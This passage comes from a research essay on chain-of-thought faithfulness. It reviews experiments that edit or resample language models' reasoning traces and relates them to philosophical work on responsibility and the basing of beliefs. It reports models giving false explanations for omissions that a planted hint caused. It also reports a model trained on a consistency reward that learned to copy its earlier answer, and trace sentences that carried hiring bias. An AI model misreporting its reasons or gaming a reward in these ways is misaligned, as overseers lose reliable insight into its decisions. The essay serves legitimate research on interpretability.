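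Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", which they think is a better description than "post-hoc reasoning". If they are right, the trace helped determine the answer but had an unstated bias. However, they selected questions on which the hint was effective, and other research they cite found that hints usually don't change the answer.

This experiment is a problem for a strict version of the objection. Macar and colleagues count sentences from a different context as off-policy, and these traces came from a different prompt, yet they changed the answers. Apparently, text from a different situation can influence a model if it reads naturally enough that the model does not go back and correct it.

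In another case study, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The researchers gave the same résumé different names to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They collected 500 traces for each version, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their average effects. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by up to 7.5 percentage points, apparently because the model then applied a lower standard than it would for hiring. Mentioning that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance by 5.9 points for one résumé.

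Sentences that helped or harmed a candidate appeared at somewhat different rates for Black women and White men. In a separate statistical analysis, these differences explained, on average, 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender on the decision, though the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. The trace almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender as a reason. Speaking Spanish does not seem like a good reason to reject someone for an IT job, so this is another case where a trace influences the answer without making the model responsive to good reasons.

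### Foreign text that changes answers

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* provides strong evidence that off-policy edits can change a model's answer, which would rarely happen if models simply ignored text they would not have written. The experimenters asked three models for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose requests for which one item almost always appeared. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning that decided to leave that item out. An "extreme" hint gave the reason for avoiding Einstein as his being human and the writer hating humans, while a "plausible" hint gave the reason that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. When the model left the item out, the experimenters asked it why.

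| Model | Item included without hint (%) | With extreme hint (%) | With plausible hint (%) | Admitted extreme hint (%) | Admitted plausible hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The hints lowered the rate at which the item appeared by 56 to 93 percentage points. Asking for eight items instead of five weakened the effect, but it remained large. When asked about the omission, the models often gave a different explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. While Qwen3-8B explained itself, its activations correlated with a pattern associated with sycophancy, with a correlation of up to 0.56. That does not show that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

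These results show that inserted text can strongly influence models, but they are much weaker evidence that models weigh the reasons in it. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out more often for the absurd reason than for the plausible one. The hint with the absurd reason was also more emphatic, with capital letters and a repeated ban, so the model may have followed it as a command. It had little reason not to, because a list without Einstein is still an acceptable answer. The vague doubts in the blackmail scenario contained no instruction, which may help explain why they had so little effect.

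The same study tested a hint to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list of important American presidents, putting it in three different places. The hint was worded as "my own decision". DeepSeek-R1 treated it as the user's request even with that wording when it was in the user's message. When it was in the system prompt, where developers put general instructions, the model attributed it to "the assistant's think section". When it was in the trace, the model continued as if the decision were its own. The model left Lincoln off the list in all three cases. This is only one example, and the model may have been repeating the hint's wording, but it suggests that models do not automatically treat inserted text in the trace as someone else's words.

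*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced entire reasoning traces in models that choose movements based on images and instructions. The decisions changed even though the images and instructions stayed the same. The models might just have copied phrases such as "turn right", so the experimenters also inserted plausible reasoning that led to a wrong conclusion. Performance collapsed to about the same extent, which they take as evidence that the models followed the conclusion and not just particular words.

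Models can also disregard inserted text that they should use. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, gave three models correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. The models often kept reasoning and ended with a wrong answer. So researchers cannot assume either that a model will ignore inserted text or that it will treat that text like its own.

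### Whether models notice the edit

If models regularly recognised edits, they might be reasoning about the experiment instead of the problem. Napa and colleagues tested four open models released by May 2026. When not warned that someone might have changed the trace, the models detected edits no better than chance. Even when warned, they often failed to notice that the second half of a trace was missing.

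They also told the models that one step had changed and asked which. The models almost never found a missing or paraphrased step, but they located an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. When the inserted step was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the reasoning, accuracy on a related test fell well below chance. This suggests that models notice whether text looks out of place more than whether they wrote it. Inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia is therefore risky, because the model may notice it, but inserting a well-written wrong step is fairly safe.

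A stronger model did somewhat better. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbusters, and kept the questions on which each model's preference was stable. They then inserted text that argued for the option the model did not prefer. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, correctly said that some of the text was not its own in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted. It never said this about unedited text. More detailed questioning raised the highest figure to 95%.

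Wang and colleagues also found that Claude returned to its original preference in 49% of cases when the inserted text took the form of reasoning. In about half of those cases, it did not identify the text as foreign. In 11% of all cases, it identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway. Rewriting the text in another model's style made the Claude models more likely to notice it but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Whether the text conflicted with the model's usual preference had a much stronger effect on whether the model followed it.

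These results support one version of the objection better than the other. The idea that models recognise edits as someone else's words has limited support. When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue edited conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever pointed out the edits unprompted. The idea that edits make models return to their usual answers has better support, since this can happen without recognition. But this doesn't have to involve a different mechanism. A person who prefers indie games may go on preferring them after hearing a weak argument for blockbusters, and we would not usually say they had stopped reasoning normally. Whether it is reasonable for a model to return to its usual answer depends on how good the inserted argument was.

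Wang and colleagues could not edit the hidden reasoning of closed models, so they put text that looked like reasoning into the visible reply. In a separate test with records of programming tasks, some models were more willing to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident. A model that says "this isn't mine" may therefore be reacting to the work's failure or to stray formatting.

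### What resampling cannot reach

Resampling avoids most of these problems because the model writes the replacement itself, but this also means it can test only ideas the model already tends to write. If an idea appears in one out of 1,000 continuations, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Resampling also takes a lot of compute. Generating 100 continuations from each sentence of an average-length trace in Bogdan and colleagues' experiment would produce 14,400 partial traces for one answer to one problem.

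This matters for testing responsiveness to reasons, which depends on what the model would do if it had sufficient reason to answer differently. A model working on the original question about the pens has no reason to write that the voucher has expired, and would be making a mistake if it did. Resampling from that trace, however many times, would therefore not show whether the model can recognise an expired voucher. Similarly, we learn little about how a person would respond to news they have never heard from the way their thoughts wander by chance. Fischer draws a related distinction between the mere possibility that something else happens, perhaps by accident, and the ability to do it.

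An unfamiliar reason has to come from outside, but a researcher can put it in the question instead of the trace. With the expiry date in the question, the model can reason from the beginning, which leaves the mechanism intact. If the answer changes to £24, the researcher can resample the sentence in which the model mentions the expiry. If most of the runs that never mention it go back to £19, that would be good evidence that the answer changed because the model noticed the reason, and not just because the reason was in the question.

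## Whether answers change in the direction the reasons support

Suppose a researcher makes 100 edits to the problem about the pens. Fifty give the model a good reason to change its answer, such as a new price, and fifty give it a bad one, such as a slip in the multiplication. One model changes its answer after every good reason and never after a bad one. A second does the reverse, and a third changes its answer half the time regardless of the edit. All three change about 50 answers, so a count of changed answers can't distinguish a model that responds to reasons from one that is suggestible or erratic.

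To test whether answers change in the direction the reasons support, researchers have to know in advance how each edit should affect the answer. Some choose tasks in which the intermediate steps determine the answer by rule, so every edit to a step implies one particular answer. Others change the question so that the right answer changes in a known way.

### Tasks where a rule fixes the answer

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in a structured form before giving a decision. Developers like these forms because people can inspect and correct them. For example, a teacher who disagrees with one line of a model's marking rubric can change that line and expect the grade to change accordingly.

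The tests used four sets of tasks. In RiceChem, the model marks each item of a rubric true or false for a student's chemistry answer, and the grade is the number of true items. In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then declares the claim supported or refuted. In TabFact, it writes a formal query to check a statement against a table and gives the query's result. In CRUXEval, it lists the value of each variable as a short Python program runs and then gives the program's output.

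The twelve models had from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Somov and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode in models that had one, so their results concern short, structured traces rather than the long ones that reasoning models write. After each edit they forced an answer, so the model only had to complete a line such as "Final grade".

In one RiceChem case, a student explained why removing each successive electron from silicon takes more energy. Qwen3-8B marked seven of the eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed the item about how potential energy relates to ionization energy from true to false. That left six true items, and the model gave a 6.

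Somov and colleagues calculate two consistency scores. Let m be the form the model filled in, y its answer, m\* the edited form, y\* the answer after the edit, and C the rule that turns a form into an answer.

F_ID = share of cases where C(m) = y

F_Strong = share of cases where C(m) = y and C(m\*) = y\*

The silicon case counts towards both scores because the rule and the model both give 7 before the edit and 6 after it. If the model had repeated its 7, the case would have counted only towards F_ID. The gap between the scores is the share of cases in which the model's answer matched the rule's before the edit but not after it.

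Somov and colleagues report an average gap of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four sets. Their averages seem to leave out the largest model, Qwen3-235B. The following figures are averages of their published results over all twelve models.

| Task | Answer matches form before edit (F_ID, %) | Answer matches form after edit (%) | Both (F_Strong, %) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
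| RiceChem | 63 | 58 | 46 | 18 |
| AVeriTeC | 70 | 55 | 46 | 24 |
| CRUXEval | 46 | 30 | 23 | 24 |
| TabFact | 29 | 48 | 22 | 7 |

The gap probably exaggerates how often models ignore edits, because F_Strong requires two successes. Suppose a model never ignores an edit but makes a random slip in 20% of its sums. It would score 80% on F_ID and 64% on F_Strong, a gap of 16 points. Comparing the match before and after the edit is more informative. By that measure, the models did slightly worse after the edit on RiceChem, about 15 points worse on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, and considerably better on TabFact.

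A model can fail F_Strong even when it follows a correction. In another RiceChem case, Qwen3-8B marked four items true but gave a grade of 6. When the researchers replaced its form with the correct one, which had two true items, the model gave the grade that form required, a 2. The case still fails F_Strong because the original grade did not match the original form.

### Easier to disrupt than to correct

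That second case was a correcting edit, which Somov and colleagues made when the model's form was wrong. When the form was right, they made a corrupting edit, which introduced an error. In most models and tasks, answers followed corrupting edits more often than correcting ones. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC.

This looks like the opposite of responsiveness to reasons. A good reasoner should be easier to correct than to disrupt. After a correcting edit, the form and the question support the same answer, but a corrupting edit makes the form conflict with the question, which the model can still see.

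However, every correcting edit applies to a case the model has just got wrong, and every corrupting edit to one it got right, so some of the difference may come from the difficulty of the cases. A fairer test would corrupt a form and later restore it, so that both edits applied to the same case.

It is also unclear how a model should respond to a corrupting edit. One of the Python programs in Somov and colleagues' paper adds 1 to a number and doubles the result, so an input of 3 gives 8. The trace correctly records an intermediate value of 4. If a researcher changes this to 7, the trace leads to 14, and only 14 counts as faithful. But the program still returns 8, so a model that disregards the trace and answers 8 is correct.

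This may explain why some of the models that are better at programming did worst. Qwen3-1.7B's answers matched its traces in 26% of cases both before and after the edit. The match rate fell from 66% to 27% for the 32-billion-parameter version, and from 74% to 17% for the 235-billion one. Somov and colleagues think the stronger models worked out the answer from the program, so they didn't have to rely on the trace. A human programmer who noticed the 7 would do the same. Corrupting edits therefore show what a model follows, but correcting edits are better evidence of whether it follows good reasons.

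### Tools, instructions and training

A model may also fail to follow an edited form because it can't apply the rule reliably. To test this, Somov and colleagues gave eight models a tool that took the model's form, applied the rule, and returned the answer. In most cases the gap fell below 3 points, but on RiceChem it remained at 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B.

They conclude that much of the original gap came from the difficulty of applying the rule. But the tool also makes the task much easier in another way, because the model only has to copy the edited form and can do so without considering whether it is right or what follows from it. The small gap shows that models can pass on an edit accurately, which is useful to the teacher with the rubric, but it is weak evidence of how they weigh reasons.

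Stronger instructions had mixed effects. The researchers told the models that someone might have altered the form and that they should trust it over the original context. In the most forceful version, they described the form as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". With that version, Qwen3-8B's F_Strong rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. Some larger models improved on AVeriTeC, with Qwen3-32B rising from 50% to 76% and Llama-3.1-70B from 59% to 75%, so they could follow many of the edits they had disregarded. In AVeriTeC, the evidence for each sub-answer stays in the prompt, and without the instruction the models may reasonably have trusted that evidence over an unexplained change.

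Training had larger effects on some tasks. The researchers made pairs of responses, one that followed the edited form and one that kept the original answer, and trained two models to prefer the first. Qwen3-8B's F_Strong rose from 52% to 73% on RiceChem and from 30% to 37% on CRUXEval. On AVeriTeC it fell from 31% to 29%, although the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%. This training rewards a model for following a form whether or not the edit is correct, so a higher score may partly mean the model has become more suggestible.

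### How RFEval scores a model that rejects a flaw

For RFEval, Han and colleagues inserted flawed arguments into the traces of twelve reasoning models, on problems in code, mathematics, logic, scientific tables, medical abstracts, law and paper review. Each argument supports a particular wrong answer, so we know in advance which answer a model would move toward if it followed the argument.

Han and colleagues call the answer that a piece of text supports its stance. They divide each output into reasoning, an explanation if there is one, and a final answer, and use a language model to identify the stance of each part. An output has stance consistency if each part has the same stance as the part before it, or if the model openly identifies a flaw that justifies the change. In the edited run, the planted argument counts as the first part. Causal influence means that the stance of the model's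 reasoning or final answer differs from the unedited run. A model is faithful on an item if both runs are consistent and there is causal influence. The researchers leave out items where the model's own reasoning already supported the planted answer.

By this measure, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73.3% of cases, compared with 27.5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 26.1% for Mistral's Magistral-Small. Larger models were not always more faithful. Qwen3-32B scored far higher than Qwen3-8B (42.0%), but gpt-oss-120b scored lower than gpt-oss-20b (32.1%).

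To see what a low score means, suppose a model normally reasons that the pens cost £19 and answers £19. A researcher inserts an argument that the voucher is invalid, which supports an answer of £24. Han and colleagues' definitions then give these scores.

| What the model does next | Stance consistency | Causal influence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to £24 and answers £24 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
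| Points out the flaw, reasons to £19 and answers £19 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Reasons to £24, then answers £19 without explanation | No | Yes | 0 |
| Reasons to £19 without mentioning the flaw and answers £19 | No | No | 0 |

A model that openly rejects the flaw and keeps its answer scores 0, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed from the unedited run. Of the four models, only the one that accepts the bad argument scores 1. In an example from Han and colleagues that fits the second row, a model had found that the shortest distance in a geometry problem was 4, and the planted argument gave 16. The model wrote that the problem called for the distance, not its square, and answered 4 again.

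The definitions also produce some odd exceptions. A model that follows the flaw throughout its reasoning and retracts it only in the explanation scores 1, because its reasoning did change stance. In one case that Han and colleagues present as faithful, Magistral-Small corrected itself by rejecting a planted argument about when a confession is inadmissible. Under their definitions, that case is faithful only if the model's unedited run had supported a different answer from the one it reached after the edit.

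They use the term *silent correction* for a model that moves away from the planted conclusion without explaining why, as in the last two rows of the table. But a model can do this without correcting anything, as their example shows. The planted argument was that an auctioneer could refuse a woman's bid, so she had no claim against him. The model, gpt-oss-20b, agreed that she had no claim but chose a different option with the same verdict.

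Han and colleagues also divide the failures by cause. Lack of causal influence accounts for 54% of failures in mathematics and 51% in code, but only 19% to 25% in the other tasks. They describe failures of this kind as cases where the reasoning may shift without changing the answer. Their definition excludes such cases, because it counts a shift in the reasoning as causal influence. If the outputs that lacked causal influence met the consistency conditions, the models must have openly rejected the flaw, since that is the only consistent way to return to the original answer after an argument for a different one.

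The average score was 24% for code and 28% for mathematics, compared with 70% for law. The scores for code and mathematics may be low partly because mistakes are easiest to check in those subjects, so models can catch them.

Han and colleagues compared differently trained versions of the same models. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, lowered faithfulness from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo-3-7B. They suggest that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers but not coherent reasoning, so models learn to reach the answer whatever their traces contain.

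But lack of causal influence accounted for 69% of the failures of the MiMo version with both kinds of training. It accounted for 38% in a version with reinforcement learning alone, which had scored 58.7%. Excluding these failures, about 16% of outputs were unfaithful in the version with both kinds of training and about 25% in the other. The version with both kinds of training was therefore more coherent, and it may have scored lower because it rejected more flaws. This comparison doesn't include the version with fine-tuning alone, so it can't show what caused the fall, but it fits Li and Goyal's finding that reinforcement learning helped models recover from distractions.

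### A driving model that trusted its trace over the image

A model can reject a planted argument only if it has something to check the argument against. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, tested a driving model that had a view of the road. The model's navigation commands had an F1 score of 72.1% with its own traces, 11.8% when the experimenters substituted a fixed trace that did not fit the scene, and 16.8% when they randomly inverted the directions in the model's own trace.

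The model that wrote traces followed the planted reasoning, but it should have disregarded it because the image had not changed. The image also contained enough information to choose a command, since a version trained to give commands without any reasoning scored 73.5%.

The experimenters measured how much the model relied on each source by removing it and recording how far the log-probability of the correct command fell. The log-probability fell by 0.25 when they blacked out the image and by 1.81 when they blanked out the trace. If these are natural logarithms, the probability itself fell by factors of about 1.3 and 6. A version that gave its command first and explained it afterwards relied much more on the image, and blacking out the image lowered its log-probability by 1.27. This version also performed slightly better, at 74.5%.

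The model depended on its trace more for some tasks than for others. When it had to draw a path to a target, inverting the directions increased its average error only from 1.83 to 1.88 metres. The paper describes this damage as comparable to the collapse in navigation, but the increase is very small. Perhaps a word such as "left" almost determines a navigation command but not the exact shape of a path.

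### Changing the premises

Changing or removing a premise can give a model a good reason to answer differently. If the question no longer gives the price of the pens, the model should reply that it can't work out the total.

*DERELAB* (2026) tests models on conclusions that hold by default but that new information can overturn. For example, if a shop normally gives members a discount and Ann is a member, we can assume she gets one until we learn that her membership has lapsed. When new information changed the right answer, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 48%, but GPT-5-mini did so in only 2%.

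The results depended heavily on the type of problem. On inheritance problems, where things normally share the properties of their category, GPT-5.1 kept an outdated answer in 5% of conversations, while Gemma-4-E4B did so in 64%. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of regular receptivity is meant to detect this sort of unevenness, though *DERELAB* does not discuss their work.

The benchmark also includes updates that should make no difference. For example, once Ann's membership has lapsed, it doesn't matter to her whether the shop has cancelled the members' discount. Llama-3.1-70B responded to 84% of such updates as though they mattered, and Qwen3-32B to 79%. Qwen3-32B also often failed to respond to relevant information, and in a simple count of changed answers, these two kinds of error could partly cancel out.

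Familiarity with a puzzle can also make a model miss a change to it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) alters famous puzzles so that the answer becomes trivial. The original Linda puzzle describes a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The right answer is bank teller, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement, so the right answer is now the second option.

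OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, correctly answered an altered puzzle about chameleons, but its solution showed what the study calls context corruption, presumably material from the original puzzle. The study uses this solution as an example of "reasoning delirium". A correct answer after a premise changes is therefore not enough to show that the model's reasoning took the change into account.

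A model that fails to update may still be responding to reasons. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), researchers trained models on new facts, some of them absurd, such as that the official language of Japan is Swedish. In some cases, a model used the new fact correctly when it answered without reasoning, but when it wrote a chain of thought, it recalled the fact, identified it as fictional and went back to what it had learned before. This counts as an error in the experiment, but most people would also doubt such a claim. A test of responsiveness should use changes that a sensible reasoner would accept, or tell the model to suppose they are true.

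### Undoing the change

Researchers usually need to know the right answer to every altered question, but Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, avoid this requirement with a method they call double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, invents a change to it and answers the changed question. It then undoes the change and answers again. The score is 1 if the first and last answers are the same and 0 if they differ, whether or not they are correct.

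In one problem, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter of them are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, correctly answered that 25 were OLED. It then added a hypothetical promotion that sold five more smart TVs while the total stayed at 40, and answered 20. Finally, it cancelled the promotion and answered 25 again, so it passed the test.

Phi-4 failed on a problem about 62 toys, made up of 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 rings and some balls. It first answered that there were 14 balls. It then raised the total to 70 and answered 22. To undo the change, it put the total back to 62 but also reduced the number of stuffed animals to 6, and answered 16. All three answers were correct for the questions as Phi-4 had stated them. It failed because it had not restored the original question. A low score can therefore come from difficulty in writing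 questions rather than in responding to premises.

A high score can be misleading too, because the method does not check the middle answer. A model that answered 25 all three times, regardless of the promotion, would pass. Lin and colleagues also have the model write all three answers in one text, which lets it copy the first answer into the last. They saw this happen when they used the score as a reward to train Llama 3.2 3B and trained it for longer than they normally would. In one trace, the model wrote that its changed question called for a random number but still repeated its first answer of 55. They recommend stopping the training early, or generating the three answers separately when shortcuts are a serious concern.

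Lin and colleagues found that most of the small open models they tested were more accurate than consistent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but generally more consistent than accurate on CRUXEval. They take the GSM8K result as a sign that models have memorised answers to those problems, though the toys example suggests that badly written reversals may cause some of the inconsistency.

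They also used consistency to select answers, sampling repeatedly until the first and last answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. When they tested this on altered problems whose right answers they knew, it improved accuracy on school mathematics problems with an extra condition that affected the answer, and on problems with irrelevant information added. The Qwen models did not improve on the problems with irrelevant information, apparently because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual way of reasoning, but they did improve when the researchers gave them instructions without examples. On altered Python programs, only the Llama models benefited. Returning to the original answer therefore seems to go with handling changed premises correctly in only some models and tasks.

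The method would be a better test of responsiveness if the researcher supplied both the change and its reversal and checked all three answers. In the pen example, the correct answers are £19 when the pens cost £4 each, £25 when they cost £5, and £19 again when the price returns to £4. A model that ignores the price would get the second answer wrong, and a model that keeps its latest answer after the price returns to £4 would get the third wrong.

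## Whether a second route to the answer defeats the test

A model that can get £19 directly from the question may have used its trace to get it instead. It will still answer £19 after the trace is deleted, even if its original answer came entirely from the trace.

Philosophers call this redundant causation. Schaffer's *Overdetermining Causes* uses the term for cases where several events occur and each would have caused the effect without the others. One event may cause the effect while another is only a backup, or both may cause it together. In either case the effect still occurs when one event is removed, so a test that removes one event will miss causes of this kind.

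### Frankfurt's cases

The best-known example of a standby cause is in Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not interfere. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. If Jones is about to decide against what Black wants, Black will force him to decide the other way, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

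Jones could not have done otherwise, but Black's presence changed nothing about what happened, so Frankfurt concludes that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black. He adds that a machine or a natural force could play Black's part. He replaces the old principle with a weaker one, that people are not responsible if they acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common objection that Black needs some sign to act on, and that Jones could have avoided giving or withholding it, so Jones still has a minimal alternative. This matters for the debate about the principle, but it doesn't suggest that Black produced the decision.

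Fischer (1982), in the article "Responsibility and Control", concluded from such cases that "you can be in charge without being in control." He argued that we should judge responsibility by the path that actually led to the action, even if another path would have led to the same action.

In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) turned this into a test for the consequences of actions. Sam decides to shoot the mayor, and his friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that will make him do it if he wavers. Sam shoots the mayor without wavering, so the device stays off. To test whether the mayor's death depended on Sam's action, they ask what would have happened if Sam had not fired and the device had still stayed off. The mayor would have lived, so Sam is responsible for the death even though he could not have prevented it.

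By the same test, Joan is not responsible for a missile hitting Washington when she knows it is about to hit and can only deflect it to a less crowded part of the city. Someone else actually launched the missile, so applying the test leaves that launch in place, and the city is hit whatever Joan does. She is responsible only for where in the city the missile lands.

### What corresponds to Black

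The parts of these examples have rough counterparts in an edit test, although none of the philosophers discuss language models. The actual process is writing a trace and answering from it, the standby process is answering from the question alone, and the trigger is the researcher's deletion of the trace. By Fischer and Ravizza's method, we should ask what the model would have answered if the trace had been different and the standby process had stayed off. Truncation deletes the trace but leaves the question in view, so the standby process can still run. This is like testing Sam's part in the killing by persuading him not to fire while Jack's device is still on. The mayor dies anyway, and we wrongly conclude that Sam's original shot made no difference.

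The comparison is imperfect because Black watches and waits, whereas a language model needs no monitor or trigger. It computes each token of its answer with access to both the question and the trace, so both routes may operate at once. This is closer to another of Fischer and Ravizza's cases, in which two assassins, unaware of each other, fire at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed the victim.

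Fischer (1998), in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*, argues that both gunmen are responsible for the fact that the victim was shot, since otherwise nobody would be. If that is right, he says, a lone gunman with an idle device in his brain is certainly responsible too. Schaffer argues similarly that when two rocks shatter a window at once, each throw is a cause. On this view, a trace could be a cause of the answer even if the question was producing the same answer at the same time.

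But the 1992 test does not work for simultaneous causes, because the other assassin's shot really occurs. Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest "bracketing" the other cause, which means setting it aside and checking whether the remaining cause was part of a responsive sequence that was sufficient by itself. For a model, that would mean preventing the question from directly influencing the answer.

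It can also be hard to tell whether two causes are redundant or work together. Bernstein, in *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell Us About Overdetermination*, points out that a window hit by two rocks would have shattered with slightly less force if only one had hit it. Similarly, suppose the model in the pens example gives £19 a probability of 0.99 with the question and the trace, and 0.90 with the question alone. The answer is the same, but the trace has made it more likely. A researcher will see this only if they record probabilities as well as answers.

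Another difference is that Frankfurt can simply tell his readers what moved Jones, though he admits that this may be hard to find out in real life. In an earlier version of the example, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat if he had not already made up his mind. He may have acted on his original decision, on the threat, or on both, and an observer could have great difficulty telling which. Researchers who run edit tests face the same difficulty.

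### Basing a belief on a reason

Philosophers who study knowledge face the same problem with beliefs. A person may have excellent evidence for a belief and still hold it because of a horoscope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason *for which* the person holds it. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes a dispositional account, in which a person bases a belief on a reason if they are disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason. Truncation checks for something very similar and has trouble with the same cases. Someone who bases a belief on two good reasons may lose either one and still keep the belief.

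In 1971, Keith Lehrer proposed a case in which a belief seems to be based on a reason that plays no part in causing it. A lawyer's client has apparently committed seven murders, and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The lawyer has complete faith in fortune-telling cards, and he believes the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated argument from the evidence that proves the client's innocence of that murder. He sees that the argument is sound, but he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been caught that only the cards, and not the argument, can convince him. Lehrer thinks the argument nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge.

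Alvin Goldman replied that if the lawyer really believes in his client's innocence solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to say that he knows it or is justified in believing it. A model that gets its answer from the question and also writes a sound derivation is in some ways like the lawyer. Even if Lehrer is right that the derivation could justify the answer, it may not have produced the answer, and an edit test is meant to show whether it did.

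Marshall Swain tried to accommodate the lawyer by widening the idea of a cause. He counts a reason as part of a belief's basis if it would have caused the belief had the actual cause been absent but the reason and the belief both still been present. Without the cards, the lawyer could have believed in his client's innocence only if he no longer wanted to think the client guilty, and then the argument would have convinced him. So, on Swain's account, the lawyer does base his belief on the argument.

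Swain's account would credit a trace whose deletion makes no difference, but it may give credit too easily. Joseph Tolliver objects with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates from it how long a swing takes. She bases her belief about the time on her belief about the length, but each figure can be calculated from the other. Tolliver argues that if she had held both beliefs without measuring anything, her belief about the time would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's account would then wrongly imply that she bases her belief about the length on her belief about the time. A defender could reply that she would have had to make a new calculation, which changes her situation too much for the comparison to count.

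Post-hoc reasoning is a close parallel to the pendulum. Suppose a model settles on £19 from the question and then writes working that leads to £19. The working could have produced the answer if the model had not already had it, so Swain's account seems to make the working part of the basis, even though the model wrote it to fit the answer.

Kevin McCain's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is stricter. It requires a reason to be a direct and actual cause of the belief. When redundant causes are set aside, changing the reason must be able to change the belief. A person's reasons must also be enough, together, to sustain the belief if all its other direct causes are removed. A researcher can check two of these requirements in a model by blocking its access to the question. If the model still gives the same answer from the trace alone, the trace is sufficient.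 If changing the trace then changes the answer, the trace makes a difference when the question is blocked. Checking that the trace was an actual cause while the question was still available is harder.

### Separating the routes

Researchers can compare the two routes by changing one and holding the other fixed. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) did this with causal mediation analysis, a method that divides the total effect of one thing on another into a direct part and a part that passes through something in between. In this case, the trace lies between the question and the answer. Let A(q, t) be the answer a model gives when it has question q and trace t, and let q′ and t′ be replacements. There are then two measures:

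Controlled indirect effect = share of cases where A(q, t′) ≠ A(q, t)

Controlled direct effect = share of cases where A(q′, t) ≠ A(q, t)

A high indirect effect means that changing the trace changes the answer when the question stays the same, while a high direct effect means that the question can change the answer without changing the trace.

These measures differ from the "natural" effects in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which concern the traces a model would write itself. To find the natural direct effect of a hint, the researcher adds the hint to the question but keeps the trace the model wrote without it. To find the natural indirect effect, the researcher leaves the hint out and uses the trace the model wrote with it, much as Macar and colleagues did. Controlled effects are more useful here because the researcher can choose a trace the model would never have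 written for that question.

In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the controlled effects on 500 questions from each of several sets. They also had the model answer with the trace replaced by dots. They then repeated the tests while blocking the answer tokens' access to the question, but not to the answer options. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model.

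| Questions | Access to question while answering | Accuracy (%) | Answers changed by dots (%) | Answers changed by replacing trace (%) | Answers changed by replacing question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | Yes | 92.2 | 4.2 | 96.2 | 35.8 |
| ARC Easy | No | 93.4 | 61.0 | 96.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | Yes | 86.2 | 13.6 | 97.2 | 32.4 |
| ARC Challenge | No | 84.4 | 56.0 | 97.8 | 2.8 |

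On ARC Easy, replacing the trace with dots changed only 4.2% of answers, while replacing it with different reasoning changed 96.2%. The likely explanation is that the model can answer from the question when the trace is empty, but follows the trace when the two conflict. Without access to the question, the model was just as accurate from the trace alone, but replacing the trace with dots changed 61% of answers. The 4.2% figure was therefore low because the model could also answer from the question.

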